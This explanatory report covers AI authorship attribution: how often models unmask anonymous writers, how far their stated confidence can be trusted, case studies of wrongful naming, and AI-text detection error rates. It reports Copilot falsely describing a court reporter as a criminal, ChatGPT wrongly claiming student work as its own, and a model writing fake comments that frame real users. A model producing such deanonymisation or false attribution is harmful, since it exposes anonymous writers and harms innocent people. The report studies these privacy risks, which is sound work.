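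How often models name the right author depends heavily on how much that person has written online. The next table groups Reddit comments by how many posts and comments the user had made in the same forum over a year.

| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
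| Over 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 named the user behind 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may favour programming forums as training data because they want their models to write good code. For fiction, Fable 5.2 identified the writer for 4% of stories by writers with no profile on Goodreads, a book-review site, and for all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings there.

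A model's familiarity rating predicts success better than these outside measures. The researchers measured the difference on Reddit using the AUC, which is the chance that an account Opus 5.5 identified has a higher score than one it didn't, counting ties as half. A useless measure gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Posting activity got 0.78 and familiarity got 0.89. Even among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17–56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others.

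A low familiarity rating doesn't guarantee anonymity. Of Gemini 4 Argon's 126 correct answers on Reddit, 70 were for accounts in the lower half of its familiarity scale. Extra computation can also expose people whose accounts a model rates as only a little familiar. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its accuracy on these accounts from 8% to 38%. Its accuracy stayed at about 89% for very familiar accounts and reached only 8% for unfamiliar ones.

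A model's familiarity with a writer is also of little use for checking its answer. Writers can enter their own usernames to estimate how exposed they are, but someone holding an anonymous text can only enter the name the model suggested. The model is probably very familiar with that person whether or not they wrote the text, because it is unlikely to suggest a name it isn't familiar with.

An author's fame may matter less when the model chooses from a list. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors who worked on similar topics. The model ranked the right one first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11% on the same kind of task, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing, so chance is probably a better baseline than the researchers.

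Gloire and Mitra also found that when the model had narrowed the list to about two names, the true author was still on it 54% of the time for the most published authors on a paper and 52% for the least published. They conclude that prominence isn't necessary for identification. The result doesn't really conflict with Desai and colleagues' findings, because a model given a list only has to pick the name that fits, while a model asked an open question first has to produce the name. A manager who pastes in a list of staff may therefore be a greater threat to an anonymous employee with little published writing than a stranger who asks an open question.

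### Who gets named wrongly?

When a model names the wrong person, it often names someone who knows the real writer. Piper tested Claude Opus 4.7 on passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and it couldn't identify them. But for one friend's messages in a private chat channel, it guessed Piper and another member of the channel, both close friends of the writer. Given more passages, it named more mutual friends, and it misidentified a second friend as yet another person in the group. Piper attributes this to people picking up habits of style from their subculture.

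This kind of error is hard to catch because the evidence that seems to confirm it would fit anyone in the group. Someone who investigates the named person will find that this person knows the right people, holds similar opinions and may have had access to the same information.

Mills thinks the same episode supports the theory that Claude recognises only Piper's niche and "rounds off" the people in it to Piper. Mills has blogged under the same name for years, and predicted that Claude wouldn't come up with that name within ten tries, even given a month of daily anonymous posts. One reader of the post has hundreds of pages of technical writing online, but Opus 4.7 was hopeless at identifying them from their travel writing, even after they told it they were an academic in a certain field.

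Mills's theory can't explain most of the correct answers in the later results. Fable 5.2 identified about 225 different Reddit users across 32 forums, while a model that always named the best-known member of each forum would have found at most 32. Few of these users are famous in the ordinary sense, so the title of Mills's post, *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, is no longer good advice for anyone who posts a lot.

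The theory could still explain many of the wrong answers. Desai and colleagues don't release the models' guesses about people, so outsiders can't check whether the same few names keep coming up. In a related experiment of theirs, though, models did fall back on the best-known options. When asked which company's AI had written a text, GPT-6.1 Sol answered OpenAI or Anthropic 93% of the time, although those companies' models had written only about a quarter of the texts. If models treat people the same way, well-known writers will regularly get the blame or credit for the work of obscure ones.

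There is also some evidence that errors follow demographic lines. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) summarises two studies of this. Jasmin Wyss and Rebekah Overdorf (2025) tested authorship attribution on social media posts and found no measurable demographic bias when the true author was among the candidates. When they removed the true author, so that every possible answer was wrong, the classifier tended to choose someone from the same demographic group as the real author. This matters for an employer whose list of suspects leaves out the person responsible, because the classifier may name the suspect most like that person in age or background.

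In *Attribution bias in large language models*, Eliza Berman and colleagues asked 11 models who had said a set of quotations, using speakers balanced for fame and demographic group. Accuracy differed greatly by race and gender, and the gap was concentrated in cases where the model had to infer the speaker from indirect evidence. People in the groups that models identified less accurately are less likely to get credit for their own words, though they may also be harder to identify when they want to stay anonymous. These results don't show which groups models wrongly name most often.

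Someone could also cause a misattribution on purpose. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they posted in, and had it write two comments in the style of each user. They then asked the same model who had written the comments. It attributed at least one of the two fakes to the imitated user for 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had identified from real comments. The people whom a model identifies most reliably also seem to be the easiest to frame, though the researchers didn't test whether the fakes would fool a person or a different model.

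### What stated confidence is worth

The study's detailed figures on confidence cover the stories, papers, Reddit comments and published journal reviews, including reviews that are probably AI-written. They leave out the ICML reviews, so they can't be used to judge how far to trust the answers behind the 55% result. The table below scales the figures to 1,000 answers from each model and rounds them.

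| Model | Right, at 25% confidence or more | Wrong, at 25% or more | Right, below 25% | Wrong, below 25% | Wrong, at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 217 | 33 | 53 | 697 | 3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 138 | 43 | 31 | 788 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 152 | 135 | 15 | 698 | 31 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 140 | 127 | 8 | 725 | 33 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84 | 76 | 25 | 815 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53 | 667 | 1 | 279 | 51 |

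The last column repeats some of the wrong answers already counted under 25% or more.

Fable 5.2 was underconfident on average, with a mean confidence of 17.5% and an accuracy of 27%. But its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. When its confidence was 25% or higher, 87% of its answers were correct, compared with about 7% when it was lower. A model that gave 27% for every answer would match its average accuracy, but its confidence wouldn't help readers decide which names to believe.

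Accuracy at the same stated confidence also varies widely between models. Answers given with at least 25% confidence are right 87% of the time from Fable 5.2, 76% from Opus 5.5, just over half the time from the Gemini models and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 7% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A user who doesn't know this will probably dismiss a Fable 5.2 answer at 30%, which is likely to be right, and believe a DeepSeek answer at 80%. DeepSeek gave 54 correct answers per 1,000 across all confidence levels, and 51 wrong ones per 1,000 at 80% or more, so at most about half of its answers at 80% or more were right.

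Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in only three of every 1,000 answers, but at that rate a service handling a million such requests would produce about 3,000 of these errors. About one in eight of the names Fable 5.2 gave with at least 25% confidence was wrong, which is far too many to justify an accusation.

The 87% figure also depends on the mix of texts. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, note that if a system has little chance of finding the person, any name it gives is likely to be false. If Fable 5.2 were run on texts whose authors were only a tenth as likely to be identifiable as those in the test, the correct answers at 25% confidence or more would fall from 217 to about 22 per 1,000 texts. The wrong ones would rise from 33 to about 45, assuming the model made confident mistakes about unidentifiable writers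 at the same rate as before. Only about a third of the names given at that confidence would then be right. The true share could be higher, because the model may be less confident about very obscure writers, but 87% is not a safe estimate for ordinary office emails or school essays.

### Does it help to let the model decline?

Telling the model to give a best answer had a large effect on how many wrong names it gave. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 again on 500 journal reviews and 500 Reddit comments by more familiar writers than those in the main test, and compared their detailed instructions with a plain question about who wrote the text.

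| Texts and instructions | Right names | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Journal reviews, detailed instructions | 134 | 308 |
| Journal reviews, plain question | 128 | 166 |
| Reddit comments, detailed instructions | 181 | 299 |
| Reddit comments, plain question | 157 | 139 |

With the plain question, the model often named nobody. It gave about half as many wrong names as with the detailed instructions, and nearly as many right ones. The detailed instructions demanded a guess, but they also differed in other ways, such as requiring a long explanation, so the demand may not account for the whole difference. About half of the names given in response to the plain question were still wrong.

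Lermen and colleagues designed their system so that it could abstain. They had a model summarise the posts of each of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, removed direct identifiers from the summaries, and had an agent search the web for each person. The agent identified 226 correctly, got 25 wrong and abstained on 86, so 90% of the names it gave were right. The researchers could check the answers because all these users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, but such users are probably easier to find than those who try to stay anonymous. Abstention is only one reason for the system's better record, since it also had web search and each person's whole posting history.

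Another possible check is to ask the same question several times. Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 attribute 1,240 Reddit comments five times each. Its overall accuracy hardly changed between runs, but many of its wrong answers did. It gave the same answer all five times for 404 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were correct, compared with about 31% of single answers. Agreement between runs is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but not proof, because the model repeated the same wrong answer in every run for the other 94 comments.

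### A study in which confidence failed

Stated confidence looks much less reliable in Lee's own experiment. Three students, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Lee asked six models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. Random matching would get a third of them right on average.

The answers go against age stereotypes. The 17-year-old wrote in careful, formal language that happiness has many interpretations and that he was unsure whether he was happy, while the 45-year-old joked about ice hockey season tickets. Four of the models attributed the teenager's answer to one of the adults in at least half of trials, and DeepSeek V4 did so in 90%.

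The table's accuracy and confidence figures come from the basic version of the task, while the correlation combines four versions that introduced the texts differently. A positive correlation means that a model was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
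| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | none detectable |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | none detectable |

For five of the six models, confidence therefore did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Fable 5's confidence was only weakly related to whether it was right, and the relationship may be weaker than it looks, because Lee's test treats the three matches in a session as independent even though one wrong match forces at least one other to be wrong.

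The models also relied heavily on the choices they were given. When Lee removed the three labels and asked for the writers' ages, Fable 5 placed the teenager correctly only 26% of the time, and three of the models never did. Adding the irrelevant detail that the answers came from a community-college biology final cut Fable 5's matching accuracy from 94% to 69%, perhaps because the model used that detail to guess the writers' ages.

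Lee calls this a case study and warns against treating its numbers as general error rates. With only three texts, one misleading answer can determine whether a model's correlation is positive or negative. The study also had no human comparison, and many people would probably have made the same mistake about the teenager.

### How both results can hold

In both studies, Claude was more accurate than its stated confidence suggested, and DeepSeek was far less accurate. The model versions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Lee's finding that stated confidence depends more on the model than on whether the answer is right.

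The main difference is probably the task. In Desai and colleagues' test, a model either recognises a writer's work or doesn't, and Fable 5.2's confidence seems to reflect this. Asked about the short story "Lost Child", it correctly named Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence. Most of the other texts were by people it had little information about, and its confidence was low. No model had information about Lee's students, so each had to infer age from style, and a wrong assumption about how teenagers write produces an answer that seems just as well supported as a correct one.

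How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. Desai and colleagues' collection ranges from world-famous novelists to Reddit users with no history in the forum, and a model can tell the two groups apart fairly easily. Lee gave models the same three short texts hundreds of times, and their confidence hardly changed, so it couldn't show much about which answers were right. DeepSeek V4's confidence, for example, typically varied by only about five points around its average of 88%.

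If this explanation is correct, low confidence from a model like Fable 5.2 is a useful warning that it doesn't recognise the writer. High confidence is less informative, because the model may be responding only to a resemblance, as when the text is by a friend who shares the named person's writing habits or by someone imitating that person. Neither study measured how confident models are in such cases, where a wrong name is most believable.

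## What harm does being named as an author do?

Someone wrongly named as an author can lose work, friends or safety because of words they never wrote. A writer who relied on staying anonymous can lose the same things when correctly named, and can't honestly deny having written the text.

Wrong and right guesses tend to harm different people. When a model guesses wrongly, it often names a well-known writer in the field or a friend of the real author, and that person gets the blame. A model is most likely to guess correctly when the author has published a lot under a name it has learned. A correct guess does the most damage when the author couldn't safely put that name on the text, as with a harsh review, a report of misconduct or an account of abuse.

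### Exposing a writer who chose to be anonymous

Anonymous peer review protects a junior researcher who points out flaws in a senior colleague's paper. That protection is much weaker now that Fable 5.2 can name the reviewer for more than half of the ICML reviews. An offended author could hold the review against its writer years later, when deciding on a job, a grant or another paper. An employer who learns which employee reported a safety problem can dismiss that person or make the job unbearable. A survivor of abuse who writes under a pseudonym may be in physical danger if named, because the abuser could learn from the account's other posts where the survivor now lives.

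Someone trying to identify an author often already has a short list. A reader commenting on Techdirt's article gives the example of a professional who wants to anonymously add context to an accusation of impropriety at a conference. Only fifty or a hundred people might have been able to write such a post, so a model would have few candidates to consider.

Desai and colleagues measured how often models name the right person. Their results are strong evidence that these writers are exposed, but they didn't study what happens to people afterwards, so the results don't show how often anyone retaliates. The researchers also point out that deleting old posts is little help, because it doesn't remove the writing from the weights of existing models.

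Retaliation can also hit the wrong person. If a manager wrongly believes that an employee wrote a complaint, that employee may suffer everything the real author feared. The real author then has to choose between coming forward and seeing a colleague punished.

### Steven Hatfill and the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died. The FBI asked Donald Foster, the Vassar professor who had wrongly attributed the Elegy to Shakespeare, to search the letters for clues to who sent them. Foster came to suspect Steven Hatfill, a doctor who had studied viruses at an army laboratory, and in October 2003 published his case in *Vanity Fair*.

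Judge McMahon (2005) summarised the article in *Hatfill v. Foster*. Foster thought the writer was an American pretending to be foreign, because the letters misused Cyrillic characters but put the month before the day in dates. One letter misspelled the surname Troxler as "Toxler", which Foster took for a slip by someone used to writing words like "toxic". Another gave its return address as a "Greendale School", which Foster couldn't find in New Jersey. Hatfill had attended medical school in Rhodesia, a mile from a place called Greendale.

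None of these clues is worth much unless we know how many other people they fit. Nearly every American writes dates that way, and anyone can drop a letter from an unfamiliar surname. Foster found the Greendale match, which looks more striking, while searching Hatfill's past for connections. A search through another scientist's schools, jobs and travels might also have turned up a coincidence, and Foster's article doesn't include an estimate of how often that would happen.

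McMahon noted that only a few of the clues were "literary". Most of the case was circumstantial. Hatfill's movements seemed to match the postmarks of earlier hoaxes, and he had written an unpublished novel about a bioterror attack. The textual analysis gave the argument a specialist's authority, although most of the argument had nothing to do with style.

Freed (2011) reports in *The Wrong Man* that Foster first tried to interest the FBI in Hatfill in February 2002 and, by Foster's own account, heard that Hatfill had a good alibi. In April, Foster compared notes with Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a molecular biologist who had independently come to suspect Hatfill. In June, Rosenberg presented their evidence to Senate staff and FBI officials. Exactly a week later, agents searched Hatfill's flat while television crews broadcast the search live. The senior agent on the case later testified that the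 timing was a coincidence.

In August 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, publicly called Hatfill a "person of interest". The FBI followed him day and night for more than two years. Many of his friends abandoned him, and he stopped going out and began drinking heavily. The defence contractor SAIC had already dismissed him, officially because he had lost his security clearance. He then lost a post at Louisiana State University after the Justice Department told it not to use him on federally funded work. Black, in *Anthrax investigation plagues scientist*, quotes a lawyer for Hatfill who called this the "functional equivalent of blacklisting".

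Hatfill lost both jobs before Foster's article came out, so it can't have caused those losses. Foster's earlier lobbying may have contributed to the investigation, and Freed counts Foster among those who started it, but the FBI had its own reasons for suspicion. The article itself presented Hatfill, who was already under suspicion, to a national readership as the likely murderer. *Reader's Digest* then printed a shorter version.

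Hatfill sued Foster and both publishers. The New York Sun reported that the $10 million suit ended in a settlement after the two magazines agreed to retract any implication that Hatfill was behind the attacks. *Hatfill settles with Vanity Fair* (2007), from the American press-freedom group RCFP, dates the news to February 2007, more than three years after the article. The parties did not disclose the sum. Hatfill's lawyer, Zavareei, released a statement, *Dr. Steven J. Hatfill’s Defamation Lawsuit Against Vanity Fair and Readers Digest*, in which Foster and the publisher of *Vanity Fair* maintained that they had never meant to imply they had concluded Hatfill was guilty.

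The US government settled separately in 2008. According to JURIST's *DOJ Hatfill anthrax settlement may moot contempt case against reporter Locy* (2008), Hatfill received $2.825 million and an annuity of $150,000 a year for 20 years. The FBI eventually concluded that another government scientist had sent the letters.

### The people named as Bitcoin's creator

Satoshi Nakamoto is the pseudonym of whoever published the design for Bitcoin in 2008. Inventing Bitcoin was no crime, but being named as Satoshi is dangerous because it implies enormous wealth. Almost none of Satoshi's bitcoins have ever been moved, and 虎嗅网's *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts the likely holding at about 1.1 million, worth some $139 billion at the 2025 peak.

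In 2014, *Newsweek* ran a cover story identifying Satoshi as Dorian Nakamoto, a 64-year-old man living outside Los Angeles. *Fortune* (2026) calls it the most notorious of the failed identifications. Nakamoto denied any involvement and later said in a statement that the story had hurt his chances of finding work.

Ten years later, an HBO documentary by Cullen Hoback named Peter Todd, a Canadian software developer, as Satoshi Nakamoto. Todd denied it and went into hiding. Gizmodo's *Peter Todd Is in Hiding After a Documentary Named Him* reports that Todd told several journalists the claim had endangered his life. Xataka On's *A Documentary Claimed Canadian Developer Peter Todd Was Satoshi Nakamoto* repeats his statements to *Wired* that strangers were begging him for money, one of them in 25 messages over two days, and that people who falsely seem rich become targets for robbery and kidnapping.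 Hoback thinks Todd exaggerated the danger. Todd had already suffered harm from the begging messages, while the risk of kidnapping is a prediction, though a reasonable one for someone who is thought to be rich and has no bodyguards.

Writing style played a much larger part in the next identification. In April 2026 the reporter John Carreyrou argued in the *New York Times* that Satoshi was Adam Back, a British computer scientist who invented Hashcash, a forerunner of Bitcoin. According to the cryptocurrency news site Brave New Coin, Carreyrou's analysis found 325 distinct hyphenation mistakes in Satoshi's writing. Back had made 67 of them, and the next suspect had made 38. The site also reports that the computational linguist Florian Cafiero compared Satoshi's original paper with writing by 12 suspects. Back's was the closest, but the test was inconclusive.

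The hyphenation count does not adjust for how much each suspect wrote. Back had been one of the most prolific writers in these discussions for over a decade, and someone who writes more has more chances to make any given mistake. The figures would mean more if they compared equal amounts of text from each suspect. They would also need to include people nobody suspects, to show how many of the 325 mistakes an ordinary member of the same circle would share.

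Back denied being Satoshi. In a post quoted by Quartz (2026), he attributed the resemblance to coincidence and "similar phrases from people with similar experience and interests". This is plausible because friends and colleagues pick up each other's habits, as Piper's tests on private messages suggested. Other studies of Satoshi's style have reached different conclusions. 虎嗅网 notes that Craig Wright was among the candidates who ranked highly. He claimed to be Satoshi until the High Court in London ruled in 2024 that he wasn't and that he had forged documents on a large scale.

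The naming doesn't seem to have hurt Back's career. Roberts (2026), in *What the latest search for Satoshi means for the crypto industry*, describes a "sprawling media tour" in which Back appeared on the business channel CNBC, and cites a fellow journalist's suggestion that the publicity suited Back because he was promoting a company that holds bitcoin. 채 (2026) reports in *애덤 백, 이더리움 "명백히 망가진 아키텍처" 직격…비트코인 약 3분의 1도 공개키 노출* that in October Back was still chief executive of the Bitcoin company Blockstream and was publicly praising Satoshi's grasp of distributed systems.

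Back and Todd faced the same claim with very different results. Back was already a public figure with a company and easy access to the press. Most people a chatbot might name have neither, and would find it much harder to make a denial widely known.

A denial also proves little, since the real Satoshi would presumably deny it too. Signing a message with one of Satoshi's original private keys would be the strongest proof of being Satoshi, but failing to sign one doesn't prove that someone isn't. An alibi can help. Hal Finney, another popular candidate, was running in a race while Satoshi was sending emails. A signed message from the real Satoshi would clear everyone else, but 虎嗅网 warns that quantum computers may one day be able to work out the early keys, after which a signature would prove nothing.

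Back may still be Satoshi. If he is, the *Times* harmed him by exposing a secret he had kept for 17 years, not by naming the wrong person. The technology writer Om Malik, whom Roberts quotes, objects to this "unmasking impulse", arguing that Satoshi wasn't hiding any wrongdoing. The public can't tell which harm the article did, and neither could someone who asked a chatbot who wrote an anonymous text and got a plausible name.

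### A court reporter whom Copilot described as a criminal

Martin Bernklau's case shows how a model can harm someone because of what they actually wrote. Bernklau had covered German criminal trials for years when, in 2024, he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it presented his articles. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024).

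The likely cause is that his name appeared next to descriptions of these crimes in many articles, and the model learned the association without learning that he was the writer rather than the subject. Nobody outside Microsoft can confirm this from the answers alone. If this is right, the people most at risk are those whose work regularly puts their names beside other people's crimes, such as reporters, defence lawyers and expert witnesses.

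Microsoft responded by having Copilot give a fixed answer to questions about Bernklau, explaining the mistake and stating that he is innocent. This protects him only when users ask Copilot about him. But this kind of remedy relies on the victim discovering the error, and most people have no reason to keep asking chatbots about themselves. The fixed answer also tells everyone who asks about Bernklau that a chatbot once linked him to these crimes.

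Copilot accused Bernklau without anyone asking it to identify an author. In the Back case, Quartz describes the writing analysis as AI-assisted, but Techdirt points out that Carreyrou didn't use the kind of chatbot that Piper tested. Techdirt adds that he eventually relied on a more hands-on reading of vocabulary, hyphens and British spellings. Desai and colleagues mention a 2026 dispute over a story prize, in which the magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written the story, but other people had already made that accusation. None of these cases involves a chatbot guessing an author and a user then accusing that person. Such cases would be hard to count, because a manager who privately asks a chatbot who wrote a complaint doesn't need to tell anyone where the suspicion came from.

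### Does hedging protect the person named?

Assistants often soften a guess with "perhaps" or a percentage. Foster hedged too, calling part of his theory "my hypothesis" and his verdict on Hatfill "my opinion", and adding that Hatfill would "remain innocent until proven guilty". McMahon ruled in 2005 that readers could still fairly take the article to mean that Hatfill had committed the murders. She was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so she assumed Hatfill's version of the facts was true.

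McMahon considered the article as a whole, and most of it was details pointing to one man. An appeals court had taken the same view of *New York Times* columns in which Nicholas Kristof also asked readers to presume that Hatfill was innocent. An assistant's reply can be structured much like Foster's article, with a cautious sentence followed by a name and then eight specific reasons to believe it.

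Leaving out the name may not help much either. Kristof at first wrote only of a "Mr. Z". Rosenberg circulated a "Possible Portrait of the Anthrax Perpetrator" and later denied having identified anyone, but Freed writes that the details made clear whom she meant. If an assistant declines to name the author of a complaint but describes her as a senior nurse who trained in Ireland and recently changed wards, her colleagues will know who she is.

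A court decides what a reasonable reader could conclude, but psychologists have tested how people actually respond. In a 1981 study by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people read headlines and rated the person in each one. They thought worse of someone when the headline was a question about whether that person had links to wrongdoing. Headlines denying the link had a similar but weaker effect. Distrust of the source reduced these effects less than it reduced the effect of direct accusations.

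Some of this effect probably carries over to a chatbot's answer, because "perhaps X" is similar to "Is it X?" But the people in the experiment were judging strangers from a single line. Someone who asks a chatbot about a colleague already has an opinion of that colleague, which could make the suggestion easier or harder to believe. A figure such as 30% also gives the reader a clearer reason for doubt than a question mark does.

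Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers to general questions were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. Hedging that matches the model's confidence can therefore help, but a long list of clues after the name may undo some of the benefit. The questions had answers that someone could look up, and the participants had no grudge against anyone, so the results may be too optimistic for a user who is angry about an anonymous review.

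Correcting a wrong name is also difficult. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire, one of which withdrew an earlier explanation of the cause. Many readers kept relying on that explanation even though they remembered the correction. The correction worked better when it gave a different cause. If the same is true of authorship, the best way to clear someone wrongly named would be to reveal the real author, who may have good reason to stay anonymous.

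Suppose an assistant answers "perhaps X, 30%". If the figure is accurate, a user who makes accusations based on such answers will accuse an innocent person seven times out of ten. But models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. The same "30%" could understate the chance that X wrote the text if it comes from Fable 5.2, and overstate it if it comes from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

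The hedge barely protects a writer whom the model names correctly. Someone who wants to find the author needs only a name to start from, and can then compare X's job, travels and acquaintances with the text. If X didn't write the text, the same investigation may not clear them, because people who look for matches tend to find some. Roberts thinks this kind of confirmation bias misled Carreyrou about Back, and Foster's own searches kept making Hatfill look guiltier. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Is “Satoshi Nakamoto” Really Adam Back?*, found the *Times* article convincing but added that "it's written to be convincing", and took no view on whether Back was Satoshi.

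## Can a model's answer support an accusation of plagiarism or hidden AI use?

A model's answer can be a good reason to investigate, but it can't prove plagiarism or hidden AI use by itself. The best models now distinguish human from AI prose very accurately, so their answers to that question deserve some weight. A model's remark that a passage "sounds like" a certain writer deserves very little weight, because having a similar style isn't plagiarism.

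### Three accusations and the proof each needs

A teacher or editor may suspect any of three kinds of cheating, and a writer can be guilty of one but not the others.

| Accusation | What the accuser has to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The text repeats an earlier work without credit | The earlier work itself |
| Having someone else write it | The accused isn't the author | Samples of the accused's own writing |
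| Undisclosed AI use | A model supplied wording or ideas, and the rules forbade this or required the writer to declare it | AI-text detection, drafts and the rules |

Suppose an assistant replies that a student's paragraph sounds like George Orwell. The student may have read a lot of Orwell. If the assistant names a particular essay as the source, the accuser has a claim to check. They need to find the essay, confirm that it was published first, and compare the two texts, because the model may have made up the source. If nobody can find an earlier text that matches, there is no evidence of copying, however confident the model's answer sounded.

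A match can also have an innocent explanation. Both writers may be quoting the same third text or using a standard phrase, or the student may have credited the source in a footnote that the accuser left out when pasting the text.

The accuser has to compare the essay with the student's own work to show that someone else wrote it. A chatbot has probably never seen a typical student's writing, so it can't tell whether an essay sounds like theirs. A teacher could paste in earlier essays of a similar kind, but a match means little without knowing roughly how many other students would match equally well. A sudden improvement in style is weak evidence of a ghostwriter, because a student's writing may also improve after a year of feedback.

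The text alone can be strong evidence only when the accusation is undisclosed AI use, and even then the accuser has to show that the writer broke a rule. The rules are often unclear. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites an analysis of 24 academic integrity policies, which defined permitted AI use inconsistently and often left much to the individual instructor.

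Many accusers judge by how the writing sounds. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes Jenny Campbell, a deaf Reddit user who learned to write carefully because she struggled to make herself understood as a child. Other users accused her of being a chatbot about a dozen times in five months. She stopped using em dashes and began making mistakes on purpose. Research supports some of the familiar signs of AI writing. The statistician Alex Reinhart and colleagues found that ChatGPT used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did. But Reinhart told WHYY that some of these patterns have shrunk or disappeared in newer versions, and a person can use any of them.

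### The teacher who asked ChatGPT

In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce told students, some of them about to graduate, that he had pasted their last three assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He refused credit for work that ChatGPT's answers identified as its own. The university held back some diplomas while it investigated.

*Rolling Stone* reported that a Reddit user then showed ChatGPT part of the instructor's doctoral dissertation, on pig farming. ChatGPT replied that a program like itself could have produced the passage. The university cleared several students, and one student admitted to having used ChatGPT in the course. According to the university, nobody failed the class or missed graduation because of the affair.

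ChatGPT could not look up whether it had written the assignments, because it couldn't see other people's conversations. It could only judge the text, and models of that period did this badly. Desai and colleagues later tested 72 models on 860 documents, asking each model who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. GPT-4o, which came out more than a year after the Texas case, was right about the prose 55% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in November 2026.

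### How good is detection now?

In their largest test, Desai and colleagues ran ten models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. They measured the false positive rate, the share of human texts that a system wrongly flags as AI, on the 9,687 English texts they were most confident people had written.

| System | Human texts wrongly flagged | Fully AI texts caught | Human texts rewritten or edited by AI, caught |
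|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 99% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | 99% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 93% | 63% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 97% | not scored |

Pangram is a commercial detector trained for this task, and the best general models now match it. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of the 9,687 human texts as AI-written, and Pangram flagged none. These counts are too small to show which is better. Even with no errors in this test, Pangram's true rate of false flags could plausibly be as high as 0.03%. One of the study's authors works for Pangram Labs, but other tests had similar results. Epoch AI found in July 2026 that Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, though detectors sometimes missed AI text that imitated real authors. In September the testing company Vals AI published *Has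 the Bitter Lesson Come for AI Detectors?*, which used private writing samples. Desai and colleagues report that it found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors.

The results were weaker on new text. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every model in that test. Pangram labelled 812 of them human. Carbon flagged 0.5% of these (about four), and the other leading models flagged up to 5%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 21%.

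Some of these may not be mistakes, since nobody could confirm who had written the articles. The test takes Pangram's labels as correct, so if Pangram missed an AI-written article, any model that flagged it would be scored as making a false positive. Carbon also did not flag 22% of the 188 articles that Pangram labelled as AI. The two systems disagreed much more often than their near-perfect scores on the older human texts would suggest.

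The wording of the question also affects the answer. In an earlier test on about 5,500 documents, Desai and colleagues compared a bare question with longer instructions that defined the terms and asked for structured reasoning. Some documents contained a person's ideas in prose that AI had written or edited. GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly credited AI with the ideas in about 36% of these when given the bare question and about 3% when given the final instructions. A teacher who types a one-line question into a chatbot therefore can't assume that the published error rates apply.

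A model that correctly recognises AI text may still name the wrong AI. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but it attributed almost all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. It never named the exact model for texts from 24 models released in 2026. An accusation that a student used a particular chatbot needs other evidence, such as account history.

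### How many honest students would be flagged?

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 10%. A detector that catches 97% of AI essays will flag 970 of the 1,000 and miss 30. The number of false accusations depends on what happens to the other 9,000:

| False positive rate | Honest students flagged | AI-written essays flagged | Honest students as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
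| 0.01% | 1 | 970 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 970 | 4.4% |
| 1% | 90 | 970 | 8.5% |

A flag is very strong evidence at the lowest false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.5%, about one in 23 flagged students is innocent, and no one can tell which one from the score.

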